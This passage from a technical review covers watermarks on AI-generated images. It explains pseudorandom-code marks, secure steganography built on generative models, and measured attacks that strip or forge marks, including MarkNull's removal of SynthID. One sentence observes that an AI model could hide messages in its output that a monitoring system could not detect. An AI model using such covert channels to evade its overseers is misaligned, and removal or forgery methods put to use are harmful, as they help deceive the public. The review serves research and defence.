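
The number λ sets the strength of the key, and negl(λ) stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for any fixed c. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time and number of prompts grow no faster than a polynomial in λ. The name is misleading because the key holder can still detect the mark. The definition describes how difficulty grows with λ but doesn't specify how long a particular key will remain secure.

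Ordinary editing does not expose an undetectable mark. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) explain in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that marked and unmarked pictures remain just as hard to tell apart after any efficient edit made without the key. Otherwise, a tester could break the scheme by applying the edit before testing the pictures.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn introduced a way to meet this definition in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Their codes combine encryption with error correction. The encoder returns a new string each time, even for the same payload. The strings look random without the key, but the key holder can recognise one even after many of its bits have changed. Gunn and colleagues use such a string to set the signs of the starting noise values and draw their magnitudes at random.

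The secret key lists thousands of small groups of positions, with three positions per group in most of their experiments. Leaving aside a secret mask, the encoder picks a string in which every group contains an even number of ones, then flips a few bits at random. An unrelated picture passes about half of these parity checks. If a fraction p of the signs is wrong and the errors are independent, a marked picture passes a check on t positions with probability

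½ + ½ × (1 − 2p)ᵗ

If one sign in ten is wrong, 76% of checks pass with groups of three and 60% with groups of seven. Over thousands of checks, both rates stand out from 50%, but smaller groups tolerate more damage.

The proof of undetectability relies on the code's security, which means that its strings can't be told apart from coin flips. If a program could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, someone could break that security by taking any string, using it as the signs of the noise, generating a picture, and running the program on it to tell whether the string came from the code or from coin flips.

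Gunn and colleagues also prove that, for any picture made independently of the key, the detector's false positive rate cannot exceed a limit the operator chooses in advance. The randomness in this calculation comes from the key, so the proof does not need the fair-coin assumption.

To test secrecy in practice, they trained a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It memorised the training set but scored 50% on new pictures. The same classifier learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. The table shows results on prompts collected from Stable Diffusion users. The distance in the table compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. Unmarked output scores 63.5.

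| Design | What carries the mark | Payload | Distance from unmarked output | Learned by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom code | Signs of the noise, new each time | 512 bits | 63.7 | No |
| Tree-Ring | Rings in the noise | None | 68.7 | Yes |
| Gaussian Shading | Signs of the noise, repeated | 256 bits | 69.9 | Yes |
| Stable Signature | Weights of the latent decoder | 48 bits | 70.1 | Yes |

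A classifier's failure to find the mark is weak evidence that an adversary who knows how the code works would also fail. Gunn and colleagues describe a search for the secret groups that takes about n² steps for groups of three. With n at 16,384, that is about 268 million steps, which a computer can do easily. They recommend groups of seven for cryptographic secrecy, but the detector's success with groups of that size was on undisturbed pictures.

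In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found faster attacks. They put the image scheme's actual security below 46 bits, meaning an attacker needs fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations, and report that no practical setting reaches the usual target of 128 bits. One attack recovers part of the secret key from a public key that lets anyone embed marks. That attack does not directly apply to Gunn and colleagues' scheme, where the operator keeps the embedding key private. The proof therefore holds in principle, but the settings that best survive editing offer only modest secrecy.

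*Gaussian Shading++* (2025) uses the same codes to fix the earlier scheme. A code string in one half of the noise carries a 32-bit seed, which changes how the payload in the other half is encrypted.

### Stable Signature: a mark in the weights

In Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues briefly retrain the latent decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same bit string. A separate network reads the string directly from the pixels, without running a diffusion model backwards. The network detected more than 90% of marked pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, at a false-positive rate below one in a million.

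The choice matters most when a company releases its model. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can start from ordinary noise, in which case Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code leave no mark. Stable Signature still marks the output until someone replaces or retrains the decoder. However, each copy of the model always embeds the same string, which can identify the copy but not when it made a picture. The repetition also gives observers a pattern they could learn to detect without the key.

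### The same definition as secure steganography

To measure how closely message-bearing files resemble ordinary traffic, Cachin proposed relative entropy in 1998, as *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) recounts. If P is the distribution of ordinary files and Q that of files with messages, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Perfect security means D = 0. The two distributions are then identical, so no test can separate them, however much computing power the observer has. Small deviations add up over a long file. Suppose ordinary files are 16,384 fair coin flips and a flawed encoder produces 51% ones. Each flip adds only about 0.0003 bits to D, but the total is 4.7 bits. The encoder's files average 164 more ones than ordinary files, whose count typically varies by 64 through chance alone.

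Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker standard in 2002, under which the distributions may differ as long as no efficient program can tell them apart. Yang and colleagues took their definition of a lossless watermark from this work. Their definition is the same as the definition of undetectability given above, except for the number of pictures the tester may see.

An undetectable watermark whose payload can be chosen freely is therefore a secret channel. The sender encodes a message as the payload, and a receiver who shares the key inverts the posted picture to read the message. Any efficient observer who could find the message without the key could also break the watermark's undetectability. A 512-bit payload holds 64 characters of plain text. Gunn and colleagues could recover up to 2,500 bits, or about 312 characters, from unaltered pictures. Even a mark without a payload can send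 one bit per picture if the sender chooses which pictures to mark.

Only people who control the starting noise and hold the encoding key can use this channel. The company running the server can do so, but a customer who only sends it prompts has neither the noise nor the key. Gunn and colleagues warn against using their scheme for steganography at its current settings, because occasional detection is acceptable for a watermark but would expose someone sending secret messages.

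### Perfect secrecy with generative models

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a sender cannot reach D = 0 without knowing something about the distribution of ordinary files. It also gives a perfectly secure method for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The method's hidden message rate approaches the source's entropy (its average unpredictability in bits). Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, work with independent symbols and build their codes from watermarking codes, with a secret permutation as the key. They prove that such systems can carry hidden messages at a steady rate, whereas the rates of earlier perfectly secure schemes shrank towards zero.

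Photographs fit neither model, but a generative model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text or sound. If the ordinary traffic is the model's own output, the sender knows its distribution exactly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used this in 2023 to turn steganography into a problem about couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution for two random quantities that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. Here the two quantities are the encrypted message M and the output S. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* restates their result that an encoder is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of M and S defines it.

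Suppose that a model gives the next word as "rain" with probability ½ and "snow" or "hail" with probability ¼ each. The sender writes "rain" for a 0, and for a 1 tosses a coin between the other two. Encrypted bits are 0 half the time, so all three words keep their probabilities, and the receiver learns one bit. The amount that an output reveals about the message is

I(M; S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M, S)

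where H is entropy. The first two terms are fixed, so the best encoder is the coupling with the smallest joint entropy. In the example the terms are 1, 1.5 and 1.5 bits.

Predictable text can carry much less hidden information. If the next word is "rain" with probability 0.9 and "snow" with probability 0.1, it can convey at most about 0.11 bits when the sender is encoding a single bit. With ten equally likely messages, the sender can assign nine to "rain" and one to "snow", and the word then conveys 0.47 bits, its entire entropy. This is why the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues spreads a long message over many words, each of which narrows down the possible messages.

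Researchers tested the coupling method on text from GPT-2 and audio from WaveRNN, according to *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023). Finding the best coupling is computationally intractable in general. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that the best known approximation can lose capacity at every step, because its entropy is only guaranteed to be within one bit of the minimum. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the receiver sometimes misreads bits and that computing the coupling over a full vocabulary is slow.

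Another method, from Ding and colleagues, doesn't use couplings. The sender and receiver share a random number r between 0 and 1, which points to a word in the model's distribution. If r and r + ½ (wrapping around at 1) point to different words, the sender can encode one bit by choosing between them. In the example with "rain" at 0.9, the two words differ only a fifth of the time, so each word sent carries 0.2 bits on average.

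Perfect secrecy guarantees only that the output matches what the model would normally produce. An observer who finds any AI-generated text from that sender suspicious therefore has grounds for suspicion without finding the message. The two parties also need a shared key, the same model and matching probabilities, and one altered word can change every probability that the receiver calculates afterwards.

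In image generation, the signs of the starting noise values are 16,384 fair bits. They are ideal for hiding a message, but inversion recovers them imperfectly. Gunn and colleagues recovered 2,500 bits, or 0.15 bits per value. After moderate editing, 512 bits survive, or 0.03 bits per value.

### What the public cannot see

Undetectability helps the company that marks its output by guaranteeing that no efficient measure of quality will show a loss. It also removes the shared pattern that attackers can extract by averaging many pictures. Wang, Sun and colleagues stress that it does not stop a forger who starts from a single marked picture. Gunn and colleagues add that some customers would pay extra for unmarked pictures, but that a mark only large platforms can read does those customers little harm. Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the key to companies such as Meta and X, which could filter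 mass disinformation without interfering in private use.

The same property prevents people from seeing what information their own files carry about them. Gunn and colleagues list timestamps and user IDs among the possible payloads, and in Yang and colleagues' design the operator gives each user a different payload. Yang and colleagues tested this with 10,000 pictures from 1,000 users, against a register of a million payloads. The detector named the right user almost every time under seven of nine kinds of edit, and 95% of the time after extreme brightening. Twenty bits are enough to number a million users and 33 to number everyone alive, so a 512-bit payload has ample room for a name, a time and more.

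The noise can hold another record besides the payload. *Reject and Report* describes a scheme in which an existing watermark uses the signs of the noise values, while their sizes store a 128-bit summary of the picture's content. To write a 1, the encoder replaces a small value with a correspondingly large one, which preserves the noise's bell-curve distribution. The scheme is meant to expose forgeries, but the signs also carry a serial number that is different for every picture, and a customer can see neither record.

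A company may promise that its mark encodes only "made by AI". Outsiders cannot check this by examining pictures if the mark is undetectable without the key, because pictures with different payloads all look statistically like unmarked ones and therefore like each other. Publishing the key would allow a check, but it would also let anyone detect the mark and let attackers test whether they had removed it. In a scheme with a single secret key, it would also let anyone add the mark. An independent auditor with access to the key and the marking software could verify the promise without publishing the key, though the public would have to trust the auditor. The same mathematics implies that an AI model could, in principle, hide messages in its output that a system monitoring it could not detect.

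Sharing the key more widely also creates risks. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) note that someone with an unrestricted key could scan a person's public posts and infer which topics they use AI for. They propose restricted keys instead. The provider labels each output, for instance by topic, and derives the secret behind its mark from the label. A master key works for every label, while a restricted key works only for those its policy allows, and all other marked outputs look unmarked to its holder. A conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's field, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a chair could still misuse the key on those submissions. The scheme depends on a classifier that gives two outputs from the same prompt the same label and does not change the label after small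 edits. It limits who can read a mark but does not restrict what the provider puts in it.

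## How watermarks are removed, and how well they survive

A picture can lose its watermark when someone unaware of the mark crops and compresses it, or when someone deliberately tries to destroy the mark. Designers can list the everyday edits and train watermarks to withstand them, but an attacker needs only one change they did not prepare for and can take time to find it. The best current watermarks survive nearly all everyday editing, but published attacks defeat most of them.

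### Everyday edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark that the company offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They chose 30 basic edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, such as rotating, cropping, compressing, applying a photo filter or laying text over the picture. They limited the strength of each edit so that human raters still found the picture's quality reasonable and its meaning unchanged. They tested each edit both at a random strength and at the most severe setting within those limits.

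Each watermark had to use a single detection threshold for all edits, set so that the average false-positive rate was 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues write that earlier papers neglected this. A separate threshold for each group of edits makes a watermark look more robust than it is, because an operator does not know which edits have been made to a picture.

With every edit at its most severe, SynthID-O's detector found 99.72% of marked pictures on average. Meta's WAM was next best, at 83.37%. Some of the results for the other two watermarks below are midpoints of a narrow range.

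| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| All 30, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Noise only, most severe | 99.96% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Geometric only, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Several edits combined, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

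StegaStamp survives every level of noise tested but fails when someone changes the image's geometry. Combined edits are the hardest test for all the other watermarks, and they also damage SynthID-O's payload. After the most severe combinations, its decoder reads 89.5% of the 136 bits correctly, leaving about 14 wrong, so identifying the source requires substantial error correction.

Google ran this test itself, using a list of edits it had chosen and tuned while developing SynthID. The competing designers had trained their systems on their own lists. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how closely each system's training matched Google's list, and a different list could narrow the gap. SynthID-O's near-perfect scores across all six groups of edits are harder to explain this way.

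In 2026, a SynthID mark also survived outside the laboratory, in a fabricated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell that spread across several platforms as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A case like this comes to light only when the mark survives, so it is weak evidence of how often marks survive.

### Why deliberate attacks work

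WAVES, a benchmark An and colleagues published in 2024, classed attacks as distortion, regeneration or adversarial. Goonatilake and Ateniese add a separate class for attacks that change the starting noise inferred from a picture. Each kind exploits a different feature of how watermarks work.

A distortion attack uses the same sort of edits that ordinary users make, but the attacker picks the ones that the watermark handles worst. The table above shows how much the choice of edit matters. An attacker who knew that a picture carried StegaStamp would change its geometry rather than add noise.

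UnMarker, a 2025 attack, calculates how to distort a picture to remove its watermark. A picture can be described as a sum of waves, with broad waves carrying its shapes and fine ones its texture. According to *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026), UnMarker's developers argue that any mark robust enough to survive editing has to be in the strengths of these waves. The attack therefore works without information about the particular watermark. It changes the strengths as much as it can while keeping a measure of visible difference below a limit. For marks in the fine texture, it alters pixels directly. Doing the same to the broad waves would leave visible blotches, so there it uses filters that it fits to each picture.

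Iqbal tried to exploit this division by putting two watermarks in the same picture, HiDDeN in the fine detail and StegaStamp in the broad structure. Each version of UnMarker removed one and left the other readable. Running both versions in turn removed both marks but degraded the picture more.

Regeneration attacks pass the picture through another generative model, which rebuilds it without the watermark. Compression alone removes some of the watermark. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or one for every 48. The compressing network has learned to use these numbers for what matters to the picture's appearance, so a faint pattern that contributes nothing tends to be lost. Stronger attacks also add noise to the compressed picture, which obscures a weak signal, and then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The model replaces the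 lost detail with plausible detail of its own, which doesn't contain the watermark.

Rebuilding a picture with a model works best against marks that sit on top of the picture. A mark in the starting noise, like those of Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom codes, helps determine the picture's layout, so a model that rebuilds the picture faithfully will also rebuild much of the mark.

Adversarial attacks search for the smallest change that makes the detector miss the mark. An attacker who cannot see the detector's score can train a substitute detector on marked and unmarked examples and attack that instead. This can work because, as Gowal and colleagues explain, a change that fools one network often fools another. Some attacks in WAVES need no examples. They disturb the way a public image-recognition network represents the picture, which may work if the watermark's decoder relies on similar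 features. An attacker can also add a second watermark over the first, since a watermark encoder, like an attack, makes small changes to an image that alter a detector's output.

The newest attacks target the starting noise. Anyone with a public model similar to the operator's can infer this noise much as the operator's detector does, then shift the picture towards one that different noise would have produced. Because the noise also determines the content, a large shift changes what the picture shows.

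The NeurIPS conference on machine learning hosted a 2024 contest to remove invisible watermarks, with one track for attackers who knew something about the watermark and another for those who did not. In all these attacks, the attacker has only the finished picture, but someone who holds the weights of an open model can sometimes retrain it to stop adding watermarks.

### MarkNull

*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents an attack designed to work on every type of watermark. The attacker does not know which watermark a picture carries, cannot query the detector and has never seen the same picture with and without its mark. The attacker's only tool is a public diffusion model.

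The MarkNull attack relies on the fact that an image made by a diffusion model retains a trace of the noise it was generated from. If the compressed image and the noise are treated as vectors in a space of 16,384 dimensions, the image points slightly in the direction of the noise, whereas two unrelated vectors are almost always within a degree or two of a right angle. MarkNull infers the starting noise and searches for a nearby compressed image that is at right angles to it and still looks like the original when decoded. Watermarks added to a finished image mostly disappear when it is compressed and decoded, as they do in a regeneration attack.

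Cao and colleagues tested MarkNull and seven earlier attacks on nine watermarks, with 100 pictures for each. Tree-Ring is the only one of the nine without a payload, so for it they report the share of pictures still detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The table below gives results for most of the attacks and four of the payload watermarks. The appearance score combines several automatic measures of picture quality, and higher is better.

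| Attack | Stable Signature, bits correct | VINE, bits correct | Gaussian Shading, bits correct | Pseudorandom code, bits correct | Average of all eight | Tree-Ring still detected | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression network only | 62.7% | 96.7% | 98.6% | 84.5% | 80.2% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 48.8% | 91.7% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 78.8% | 78% | 3.78 |
| CtrlRegen+ (guided regeneration) | 47.6% | 69.0% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 65.1% | 31% | 3.33 |
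| UnMarker | 93.4% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 46% | 3.02 |
| NFPA (changes inferred noise) | 48.4% | 52.8% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 0% | 1.58 |
| MarkNull | 49.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% | 51.2% | 53.1% | 43% | 3.93 |
| MarkNull-A (fast version) | 46.5% | 56.0% | 70.3% | 47.9% | 57.1% | 63% | 3.91 |

The results in the table fit the explanations above. Plain regeneration destroys Stable Signature's mark but barely affects Gaussian Shading's. NFPA, which changes the inferred noise, defeats every watermark in the table but spoils the image. MarkNull removes watermarks almost as often as NFPA and has the best appearance score of all the attacks.

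The average of 53.1% makes MarkNull look slightly more thorough than it was, because scores below 50% offset scores above it. Cao and colleagues note in their tests on video that a score well below 50% means the mark has been inverted rather than erased, so a defender can flip the bits and read them. MarkNull left Gaussian Shading at 41.6% and SleeperMark, another of the eight, at 42.9%. Its scores were an average of 7.3 percentage points away from 50% in either direction, rather than the 3.1 points implied by the 53.1% average.

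A mark can also remain more detectable than its bit accuracy suggests, as RoSteALS did under an overlay. If VINE's 64.9% bit accuracy came from a 100-bit payload that the detector already knew, only about two in a thousand unmarked pictures would match as well.

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that their attack must work. Because the generation process is reversible, any change to the finished picture corresponds to different starting noise, and

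size of the change in the noise ≤ L × size of the change in the picture

where L is a constant that depends on the model. This sets a maximum on how far the noise moves. It does not set a minimum, so it cannot guarantee that the noise moves far enough to escape a detector. The experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Some of the table's results conflict with other experiments. In the table, UnMarker leaves 91.5% of the pseudorandom code's bits readable. When Goonatilake and Ateniese ran UnMarker against a watermark of the same type, their verifier rejected all 186 pictures that UnMarker had processed. The two teams used different pictures and different tests of success, and neither result shows why the other was different. Published success rates evidently depend a good deal on how researchers configure the attack and the detector.

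An attack's speed may matter as much as its strength. UnMarker takes more than 700 seconds a picture, and MarkNull takes between 5 and 10 because it repeats its search for each one. For MarkNull-A, Cao and colleagues trained a network to imitate the search's result in one step, which takes half a second on a data-centre graphics processor. A million pictures would therefore occupy one processor for about 22 years with UnMarker and six days with MarkNull-A. Gowal and colleagues describe Google's main security goal as making attacks by outsiders too expensive at scale. MarkNull-A's speed puts that goal in doubt for any watermark it can remove.

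### Attacks on SynthID

Cao and colleagues tried both versions of MarkNull on 20 pictures from Imagen 3, a Google image generator that adds SynthID's mark. Google has not released its detector, so they used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check for the mark. Gemini no longer detected it in any of the 20 pictures. Six of the seven older attacks also succeeded every time, while the seventh, which used the compression network alone, never did. That failure is to be expected, since Gowal and colleagues say that Google specifically tested SynthID against weak regeneration of this kind.

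The attack succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts, so it usually worked under these conditions, but the sample is too small to show that it nearly always does. If the true success rate were 86%, 20 straight successes would still happen about one time in 20. The pictures also came from a single generator, and Google may have changed its encoder since.

Gemini also gives its verdict in words instead of a score, so the test cannot show whether a picture fell just below the detection threshold or far below it. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) reported in July that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when users asked about later ones. Google told the outlet on July 16 that it had fixed the fault. No evidence links the fault to the MarkNull test, but it would produce the same all-or-nothing pattern if the researchers had checked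 each batch of pictures in a single chat. Repeating the test with a separate chat for each picture would easily settle the question.

The attack changes the pictures more than the appearance scores suggest. A milder version of MarkNull, which also succeeded on all 20, left a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.4 dB between the attacked and the marked picture. This is a typical shift of about 14 grey levels per pixel, compared with one or two for many watermarks. Viewers without the original may well notice nothing, but the claim of high quality rests on automatic measures, which can miss obvious flaws.

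In April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID and to be able to strip its mark from pictures or insert it into others. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed reported for The Verge that Google said the claim was untrue, and judged that the system had "kind of, but not really" been reverse-engineered.

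One developer tried to isolate Google's SynthID watermark by averaging many AI-generated pictures that were meant to be pure black. Any nonzero pixel in such a picture must come from the watermark, according to his account in AIChief's *Googles AI watermark system cracked*. The idea is sound, because black pictures have almost no content to hide a repeated pattern. But averaging them exposes only the mark that the encoder gives to black pictures. The better Google fits each mark to its picture, the less that pattern will match the one in a photograph. The developer conceded that he could not completely remove SynthID in his tests, which is consistent with partial knowledge of the pattern. Google could also remove this source of information by leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked, an option that Gowal and colleagues mention.

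The evidence for MarkNull is stronger than the evidence for the developer's attack. MarkNull has a described method and a measured result, though the sample is small. Google denied the developer's claim, and the developer partly retracted it.

### The argument that no watermark can be strong

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) go beyond individual attacks and argue that no watermark can resist them all. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. By this definition, Google's test of 30 edits measures weak robustness. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even when the detector uses a secret key and the attacker doesn't know which method the operator uses.

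The argument starts from what an attacker wants. Someone who asked a generator for a photograph of a flooded street does not need to keep that exact photograph. Any equally good photograph of a flooded street will do, as long as it has no mark. If x is the prompt, y the marked picture and Q a score for how well a picture answers the prompt, the attacker succeeds by finding a picture y′ for which

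Detect(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a judge that can compute the quality score Q, and a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker repeatedly makes a change and keeps it only if, according to the judge, the result is still at least as good as the original.

The attack changes the picture at random, step by step, while keeping it a good answer to the prompt. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting picture, and so not on the secret key either. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any other picture made without the key, so its chance of being flagged is the false-positive rate. If the operator keeps that rate at 0.1%, a long enough series of changes is guaranteed to escape detection at least 99.9% of the time. The operator cannot avoid this by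 marking nearly all good pictures, because a detector that recognised them would also flag pictures made without the key.

Such a walk can quickly defeat the toy watermark described earlier, which raised the detector's score by 10.2 standard deviations, against a threshold of 5.1. Suppose that an attacker who doesn't know the pattern and can't see the score repaints a randomly placed 2% of the picture with each accepted change. After t changes, a share of about 0.98ᵗ remains untouched, and only that share still carries the pattern. After 35 changes the share is 49%, the score falls to about 5.0, and the typical marked picture is no longer detected.

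#### Is there a judge?

Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a picture's quality is no harder than making a good picture, so a model that can make good pictures should be able to recognise them. When they wrote, asking a model for a rating worked only for text, so they suggested using learned scoring models for images. Most of their detailed evidence concerns text. Their attack weakened three text watermarks on a language model until the evidence of a watermark was, on average, below the usual threshold of statistical significance. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, preferred the original text only slightly more often than the attacked version.

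Goonatilake and Ateniese tested the attack on images, using 50 rounds of repainting per picture and a scoring model trained to predict which images people prefer. The attack removed the pseudorandom-code mark from all 150 pictures in their main test, but only 64 stayed within the researchers' limit on visible difference from the original. Some pictures had passed the scoring model because they were as attractive as the original, although they were no longer close to it.

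Such changes to the picture hardly matter if the attacker wants a generic flooded street, but someone fabricating evidence about a particular person needs the face and setting to stay recognisable throughout. The attacker can use a stricter judge, but it will accept fewer pictures, which leaves the walk less room to move away from the mark.

#### Can small changes reach an unmarked picture?

The proof also assumes that small changes can lead from any good picture to any other without passing through a bad one, and that after a practical number of steps, the walk's position no longer depends on where it started. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking also requires a large set of good outputs. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker has no other good output to move to, but the operator can't add a mark either.

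That reply establishes that many good pictures exist, but not that small steps connect them. Views of the same street from the left and from the right may both be excellent, while every picture halfway between them is a blur. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows how many steps are enough.

In practice the attacker may not need to satisfy the assumption in full. Fifty rounds are unlikely to make a picture independent of the original, and the 64 that stayed close to the original were clearly not independent of it, yet all 150 lost their marks. The walk only has to leave the region that the detector recognises. The theorem's conditions are therefore stronger than an attack requires, so operators can take little reassurance from doubts about them.

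Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain a further advantage as models improve. They imagine a user who asks for a picture that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, strict enough that only one good picture is likely to satisfy it. A model that complied could not vary the picture to hide a watermark. They present this as a thought experiment, and models in 2023 could not follow such an instruction.

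Weak watermarks are still useful despite this result. A mark that takes some effort to remove still works against people who don't try, and it makes evasion more work for those who do. The 50 rounds of repainting, for example, were so slow that Goonatilake and Ateniese ran this attack on only part of their main collection of pictures.

### Traces of removal

An attacker usually wants people to accept a picture as ordinary, and removing the watermark may not be enough for that. Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that a removal tool also has to leave no recognisable trace of its own, a property they call forensic stealth. They define it through a test. A defender studies labelled examples of clean pictures and of pictures that a known remover has processed, and then has to classify a new one. The defender's advantage is

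2 × | P(correct) − ½ |

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. The remover is stealthy if no efficient defender can gain more than a negligible advantage.

Researchers studied six watermark removers, including UnMarker, CtrlRegen+, NFPA and the attack from *Watermarks in the Sand*. For each remover, they trained a classifier to distinguish its outputs from clean pictures, with a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. These classifiers detected between 99.1% and 99.95% of the processed pictures. A single classifier trained on all six removers detected 97.6%.

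They then measured how often a picture from each of five removers passed every test at once. The mark had to be gone, the picture could not look more different from the original than a set limit allowed, and the classifier had to fail to flag it.

| Remover | Mark removed | Close to the original | Missed by the classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 |
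| CtrlRegen+ | 96 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 |
| *Watermarks in the Sand* | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 1 |

Only 1 of 750 pictures succeeded. Nearly all the others failed the stealth test, and a classifier that catches about 99% of outputs would be expected to miss one or two anyway. The result therefore adds little to the detection rates beyond confirming that the pictures the classifiers miss do not include many successful attacks.

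The classifiers detect signs of processing, whether or not the processing removed the watermark. WatermarkAttacker, a regeneration attack, almost never removed the mark, yet the classifier for that attack still caught 99.8% of its outputs. The researchers made sure that file formats and sizes did not reveal which images had been attacked. They also ran harmless pictures through lighter versions of the same generative steps, and the classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. Full-strength regeneration for an innocent purpose, such as restoring an old photograph, might well look like an attack.

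A 1% false-positive rate limits how a large platform could use such a tool, just as false alarms limited the 2023 AI-media classifier. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the traces easier to hide. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the classifier for UnMarker caught 99.8% of its outputs overall, but only 15% of those also passed through a common smoothing filter and 41% of those resaved as JPEGs. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend treating the scores as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

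#### Why the result covers only known removers

Every classifier was trained on thousands of outputs from each remover it was meant to detect. The traces seem to differ between removers. A simple program using the combined classifier's learned features could identify the remover, or recognise a clean picture, with 97% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in the pictures each remover had processed. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect a classifier trained on the distinct traces of six removers to detect a seventh.

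*MarkNull* was not among the six. Cao and colleagues built their own detector for it, which regenerates a suspicious picture and measures how much it changes. The detector caught more than 90% of attacked pictures for SleeperMark, but the scores of attacked and untouched pictures partly overlapped for the fast version of the attack. *RemTraceNet* (2026), a later detector of removal traces, is also tied to a specified attack, and its developers did not test it against all kinds of harmless editing. It cannot recover the lost payload either.

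Attackers can also adapt. When Goonatilake and Ateniese added adversarial perturbations to the outputs of CtrlRegen+, 99.97% of the outputs evaded the existing classifier. A new classifier trained on the altered outputs separated them perfectly from clean images. A defender who can obtain samples of a new attack can therefore train a classifier to detect it, but a defender who has never seen the attack may not know that a watermark is missing.

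In another experiment, the researchers tried to steer the random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand* towards pictures without traces. Of the 30 outputs, 26 lost their watermark, but the final classifier caught all 26. The other four evaded the classifier but kept their watermark. The search may have avoided the wrong features because it had not used that classifier, or it may never have come across a suitable picture.

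#### Why traces are not inevitable

Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a perfectly stealthy remover can exist in an idealised model. They divide a picture into content s, which the attacker must keep, and detail c, which can change without anyone minding. In clean pictures, the detail follows some natural distribution R that depends on the content. The watermark replaces R with a different distribution M that depends on the secret key k:

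clean pictures: P(s) × R(c | s)

marked pictures: P(s) × M(c | s, k)

The remover keeps s and swaps c for a nearby detail c′, using a random rule T that does not depend on the key. If T turns marked detail into naturally distributed detail for every key, so that

Σ M(c | s, k) × T(c′ | c, s) = R(c′ | s), summed over all c,

then the outputs have exactly the distribution of clean pictures. No test can tell the two apart, even with unlimited computing power and the watermark's key.

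A simple case shows that undetectable removal is possible. Suppose some of a picture's detail consists of bits that are fair coin flips in unmarked pictures, and the watermark works only by controlling those bits. Replacing them with new coin flips erases the mark and leaves no trace. For real pictures, the remover would have to know which details can vary in a given scene and how they vary naturally, and the researchers do not know how to build such a remover for Stable Diffusion. Their six detectors therefore show a weakness in current removal tools, but the proof means that this weakness cannot be assumed to be permanent.

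An ordinary edit is sometimes enough to remove a watermark, so an attacker may not need a more refined method. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite work in which cropping and resizing a picture erased a pseudorandom-code watermark but left the picture looking close to the original. A classifier might detect these edits, but people often crop and resize pictures for other reasons. Whether such edits work depends on the watermark. In Google's test, SynthID-O remained detectable in 99.97% of cases after the most severe geometric edits. If a watermark survives common edits, an attacker has to use uncommon ones, which leave a recognisable trace.

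## How watermarks are forged onto other media

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a flooded street can add an AI company's watermark to it. The company's detector then reports the photograph as AI-generated, and anyone who wants to deny the flood can cite that result. In *Reject and Report*, Wang and colleagues connect this with the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain once the public knows that any picture might be fake. A forger can also add the watermark to violent or illegal pictures, which makes it appear that the company's model generated them.

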